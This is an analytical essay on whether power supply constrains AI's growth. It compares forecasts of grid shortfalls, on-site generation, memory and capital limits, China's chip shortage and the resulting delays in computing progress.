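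The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by governments, also finds that the computing used for the largest models could keep growing until around 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit in energy or chip production. But growth could still slow a lot without hitting such a limit. The review puts possible growth by 2030 at 125-fold, which is only three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Five years at that rate would give about 3,000-fold. The review also takes much of its data on computing from Epoch, so the two sources aren't independent.

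SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on AI supply chains, combines the two views. In *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), its analysts argue that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, but that by 2028 on-site power will serve over half of the data centre capacity added each year.

Much of the disagreement arises because McKinsey and the grid operators ask whether the supply already planned will be enough, while Epoch and SemiAnalysis ask what buyers will do if it isn't.

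### Does AI need more computing and more power?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most explicit argument that progress depends on computing. They measure progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while the computing used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one doubles the doubling time.)

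Two curves rising together is weak evidence, so the researchers also compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but are trained with different amounts of computing. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. This supports the model, but the evidence covers only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

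Better algorithms can replace some of the computing. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 did better on many tests. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and some have made large improvements with as few as 1,000 examples. But because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

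The link from computing to power is harder to dispute. If AI's power supply stopped growing today, companies could still increase their computing about 1.4-fold a year by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Installed computing has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, so in logarithmic terms efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth (ln 1.4 / ln 2.6 = 0.35) and additional power for the rest.

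### Can power grow fast enough?

McKinsey's projected power shortfall is the best-known number on the pessimistic side. McKinsey starts with about 40 GW of spare US capacity that can run on demand and adds about 100 GW that companies have committed to build. By 2030, 50–75 GW of old plants will probably close, while demand grows by about 120 GW.

120 − (40 + 100 − 50) = 30 GW
120 − (40 + 100 − 75) = 55 GW

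The result is the capacity still needed by 2030. Owners could supply it by keeping 60–73% of the retiring plants open, though this would cause pollution and require repairs. Some owners are already keeping plants open, but McKinsey doubts that this will be enough.

On-site power could also cover much of the gap. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment. The IEA considers 30–70% extra equipment necessary, so 75 GW could reliably serve 44–58 GW of demand. If all the equipment went to American data centres before 2030, it would roughly match the shortfall McKinsey estimates.

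That condition is very uncertain. In April 2026 the IEA expected only 15–27 GW of on-site gas at data centres by 2030. The SemiAnalysis count is newer and may include other kinds of equipment, but it counts orders, and problems with gas pipelines, permits and late deliveries could keep some of that equipment from running on time. SemiAnalysis also predicted the boom in on-site gas early and has a reputation to defend.

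Other pessimistic comparisons are less useful. Arshad reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that US data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from off-grid sources to keep their share of grid capacity at 5% through 2030. Howden considers that unlikely, but the share doesn't have to stay at 5%, and most forecasters expect it to rise.

The claim that power can't grow fast enough is therefore plausible for the American grid alone, but much less certain once we include on-site power plants and delayed plant closures.

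### Can AI companies get round a shortage?

Companies' main options are to use electricity more efficiently, pay more for it, use less at peak times, and build elsewhere. Efficiency helps least in the short run, because the growth figures already account for better chips, and companies with unmet demand use any savings to run more work.

McKinsey finds that data centres have shown little willingness to cut AI work at peak times, partly because the computing is worth far more than the power. For the same reason, they can outbid almost any other buyer. McKinsey also thinks that companies may accept interruptions if they can't get a connection otherwise, and American regulators now offer them roughly that choice.

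The Gulf states are a promising place to build data centres because they have cheap energy and money to invest, but building there has become riskier. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it thought the crisis probably wouldn't derail the overall growth of computing.

All of these options cost money, and some take years. Together they make it unlikely that a shortage on one grid would stop AI's growth, but some projects may still open late.

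### Does something else run short first?

The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital all at once. A long wait for an input doesn't by itself make it the binding constraint, because developers can order it early or do without it.

| Input | Wait or length of shortage | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2–10 years, depending on the area | On-site power, another area |
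| High-voltage line | 4–8 years | Flexible demand, sites near power plants |
| Large gas turbine | Over 5 years if ordered now | Small turbines, engines, fuel cells, solar |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years | Ordering early |
| High-bandwidth memory | Until at least the end of 2027 | Very few |
| Capital | Depends on investors | Revenue, borrowing, smaller projects |

Memory may be the tightest limit for now, even though its expected shortage is the shortest of those in the table with dates. A company that can't get enough power in Virginia can still build in Texas, but moving doesn't solve a memory shortage, because leading AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory and only a handful of factories make it. The memory must then be joined to the processor through advanced packaging, so a shortage at either step delays the finished chip.

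Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, which suggests that power was not the main limit worldwide. If it were, chips would pile up unused. Companies might stockpile a few months' worth, but they would hardly compete for chips they expected to leave idle for years.

Capital could become the limit after that. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. At $32 billion per gigawatt, the cost of the New Carlisle campus, continued growth in AI capacity would require:

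| Year | New AI capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 GW | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | 48 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| 2028 | 89 GW | $2.8 trillion |

The first figure fits current spending well. But according to Arshad, Citigroup projects that big technology companies will spend just over $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, and the current trend would require that much in 2028 alone. A Brookings study that Arshad also cites gives a higher figure of $10.3 trillion in US investment between 2025 and 2032. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, enough for about 40 GW. Unless AI revenue grows enough to support much more spending, limited funding will slow the growth of AI's power demand before 2029, whatever happens to the grid.

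Signs of financial strain appeared in June 2026, when Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in August, after examining Anthropic's finances, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI developers. The IEA is more cautious. It reports that data centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building will depend on capital markets and on the returns investors expect from AI.

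### China: plenty of power, few advanced chips

China is a useful test because its position is almost the reverse of America's. It has electricity to spare, but US export controls limit its access to advanced chips. If AI computing depended mainly on electricity, China would have the largest AI data centres.

The chips at Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia do at most about half as much computing per watt as those at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its IT power at 170 MW. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and 14–18% of its power, depending on which of Epoch's recent figures for Colossus 2 one uses.

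The site's history also suggests that power isn't holding it back. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but Epoch didn't judge it fully operational until May 2026. Another building went from the same stage to operation in under four months. Epoch gives no reason for the difference, but the missing cooling towers explain some of it. Only about 76% of the server racks in the wider Horinger area are in use, which is consistent with a chip shortage, though some spare space is normal.

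Epoch expects the next large building there to do less computing per watt than the existing ones. It would add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s and 135 MW of power demand, or about 270 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 today. Cheap, plentiful power makes these less efficient chips worth running, but it can't make up for a shortage of them.

Memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, which leaves it with about 100 times Huawei's output. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping export controls, but its numbers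 are similar to Epoch's. It estimates that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

China can do better than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The site has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s on 221 MW, and Epoch expects it to reach 388,000 on 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027. Even then it would have only about a third of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now.

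China could easily power more chips if it had them. CFR considers a case in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.7 kW with its share of the rest of the data centre, so the total would be 5.1 GW. Running them constantly would take 45 TWh a year, equal to 9% of the growth in China's electricity use in 2025.

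China's case therefore shows that ample power is not enough. We can't infer from it that the United States has enough power, because American companies have far more chips to run. But it suggests that a worldwide power shortage is not what limits AI. Export controls, which CFR defends on security grounds, keep many of the world's best chips out of China, the country with the most spare electricity.

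### Evidence of actual delays

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. This is the best-known direct evidence of chips without power. Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power already connected, so the problem was partly construction. Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long.

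National and global figures give only a rough check on how many chips sit idle. Epoch estimates that AI power capacity doubled in 2025, while the IEA estimates that AI's electricity use rose 50%. Idle chips could explain part of that gap. If they explained all of it, and every chip was running at the start of the year, a quarter of chips would have been idle by the end (1 − 1.5/2). The true share is probably lower, because the two estimates also differ for other reasons.

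Reports of delayed projects rarely separate power from other causes. Arshad reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance company Marsh expects 50–60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers are counting on. Burke, who sells insurance to energy companies, is forecasting delays of all kinds, and the schedules are ambitious.

McKinsey reports that community opposition postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026. It estimates that developers are building about 30 GW a year, so 4 GW is about half of what they build in an average quarter. Opponents often object to higher electricity bills, but also to noise, water use and AI itself. Building more power plants would address only some of those complaints.

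Counting delayed projects also exaggerates the harm, because many would never have opened. McKinsey estimates that requests for grid connections are nine times the demand it expects by 2030. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility introduced stricter terms for large users, its requests fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW. McKinsey adds that requests often outpace the supply of chips, so some developers waiting for power would have no chips to run.

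Wu and colleagues report an IEA estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. This estimate is the most useful because it concerns capacity and a specific cause. Such delays would be common, but most of the planned capacity would avoid them.

### How large would the delay be?

Suppose AI capacity would double every year without grid delays, and a fifth of each year's new capacity opens a year late. Capacity at any time is then

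0.8 × planned capacity + 0.2 × last year's planned capacity = 0.9 × planned capacity

AI would have 10% less power than planned, and continued doubling would make up the shortfall in less than two months. Even if the late fifth of projects never opened, AI would be only about four months behind. A steady share of late projects therefore sets AI back only slightly. Delays that get worse each year do much more damage, because they lower the growth rate.

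The time needed to reach 100 times today's computing shows how much the growth rate matters:

years = ln 100 / ln (yearly growth in efficiency × yearly growth in power)

If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year and power doubles each year, computing grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches 100 times today's level in 4.5 years. If power grows only 1.5-fold a year, computing grows 2.1-fold a year and takes 6.2 years to reach that level, about 1.7 years longer.

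Better algorithms shorten that delay because they get more from the same computing. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Multiplying computing by this gain gives "effective computing". How much of the delay remains depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate when computing is scarce. Researchers discover many better algorithms through experiments that need a lot of computing, so Whitfill and colleagues assume that when growth in computing slows, algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

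| Yearly growth in power | Years to 100× computing | Years to 100× effective computing, steady algorithmic progress | Same, if algorithmic progress slows with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 6.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 1.25-fold | 8.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| None | 13.7 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

(The last column assumes that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year when power doubles.)

If algorithmic progress stays steady, slowing power growth from 2-fold to 1.5-fold delays the hundredfold gain by less than four months. If algorithmic progress slows along with computing, the delay is about nine months. The actual delay is probably in between, because algorithmic progress depends on researchers' ideas as well as on experiments that need computing. AI systems also do a growing share of algorithmic research, which could speed up progress or make it depend even more on computing.

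Slower growth in computing delays distant AI goals more than near ones. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which computing grows more slowly after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. This slowdown comes from spending, but a power shortage that slowed computing growth by the same amount would have the same effect in the model. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing. If it can, these delays are probably too long.

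All of these figures measure the delay from slower power growth, whatever the reason for the slowdown. If a lack of memory or money would have cut growth to 1.5-fold anyway, energy adds no delay.

### Training runs, total use and regions

Total power supply is unlikely to limit the largest training runs before 2030. A run that draws 9 GW would use less than a tenth of the AI capacity that Epoch and EPRI expect in that year. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that AI's power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, so a developer could postpone experiments to free power for an important run. The difficulty is getting enough power at one site, which developers can solve by linking several. OpenAI's Stargate programme already takes this form, with more than 9 GW planned across seven American locations by 2029, according to Epoch AI.

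The leading developers also have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing is outside the top labs, and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If a developer started with 10% of the world's AI computing and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, its share would reach 24% after two years and 36% after three. It couldn't keep that up for much longer, and after that a general shortage of power for AI would slow its training too.

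Total use of AI is more exposed to power shortages. Customers want more AI than companies can supply, so every gigawatt that opens late reduces how much work AI does. Until the end of 2027, chips and memory will probably limit total use more than power does. If investors then keep paying for capacity to double each year, AI's electricity needs would become a large share of the growth in world supply in 2028, and power could well become the main limit. If investment slows first, the grid will have time to catch up. The IEA similarly expects bottlenecks to make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but says that easing them could allow more growth after 2030.

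Energy already limits AI in some regions. McKinsey finds that the mid-Atlantic, the Gulf Coast and some midwestern states have almost no spare generating capacity left, and that several of the most popular places for data centres are also short of power lines. A developer in Northern Virginia who can't build on-site power can't open a data centre until it is connected to the grid. The same project might open years earlier in another state, so the delay is a serious loss for the local developer but slows AI as a whole only a little. A long grid queue in Ireland or the Netherlands can also limit AI use by customers who must keep their data in that country, even when there is spare power elsewhere.
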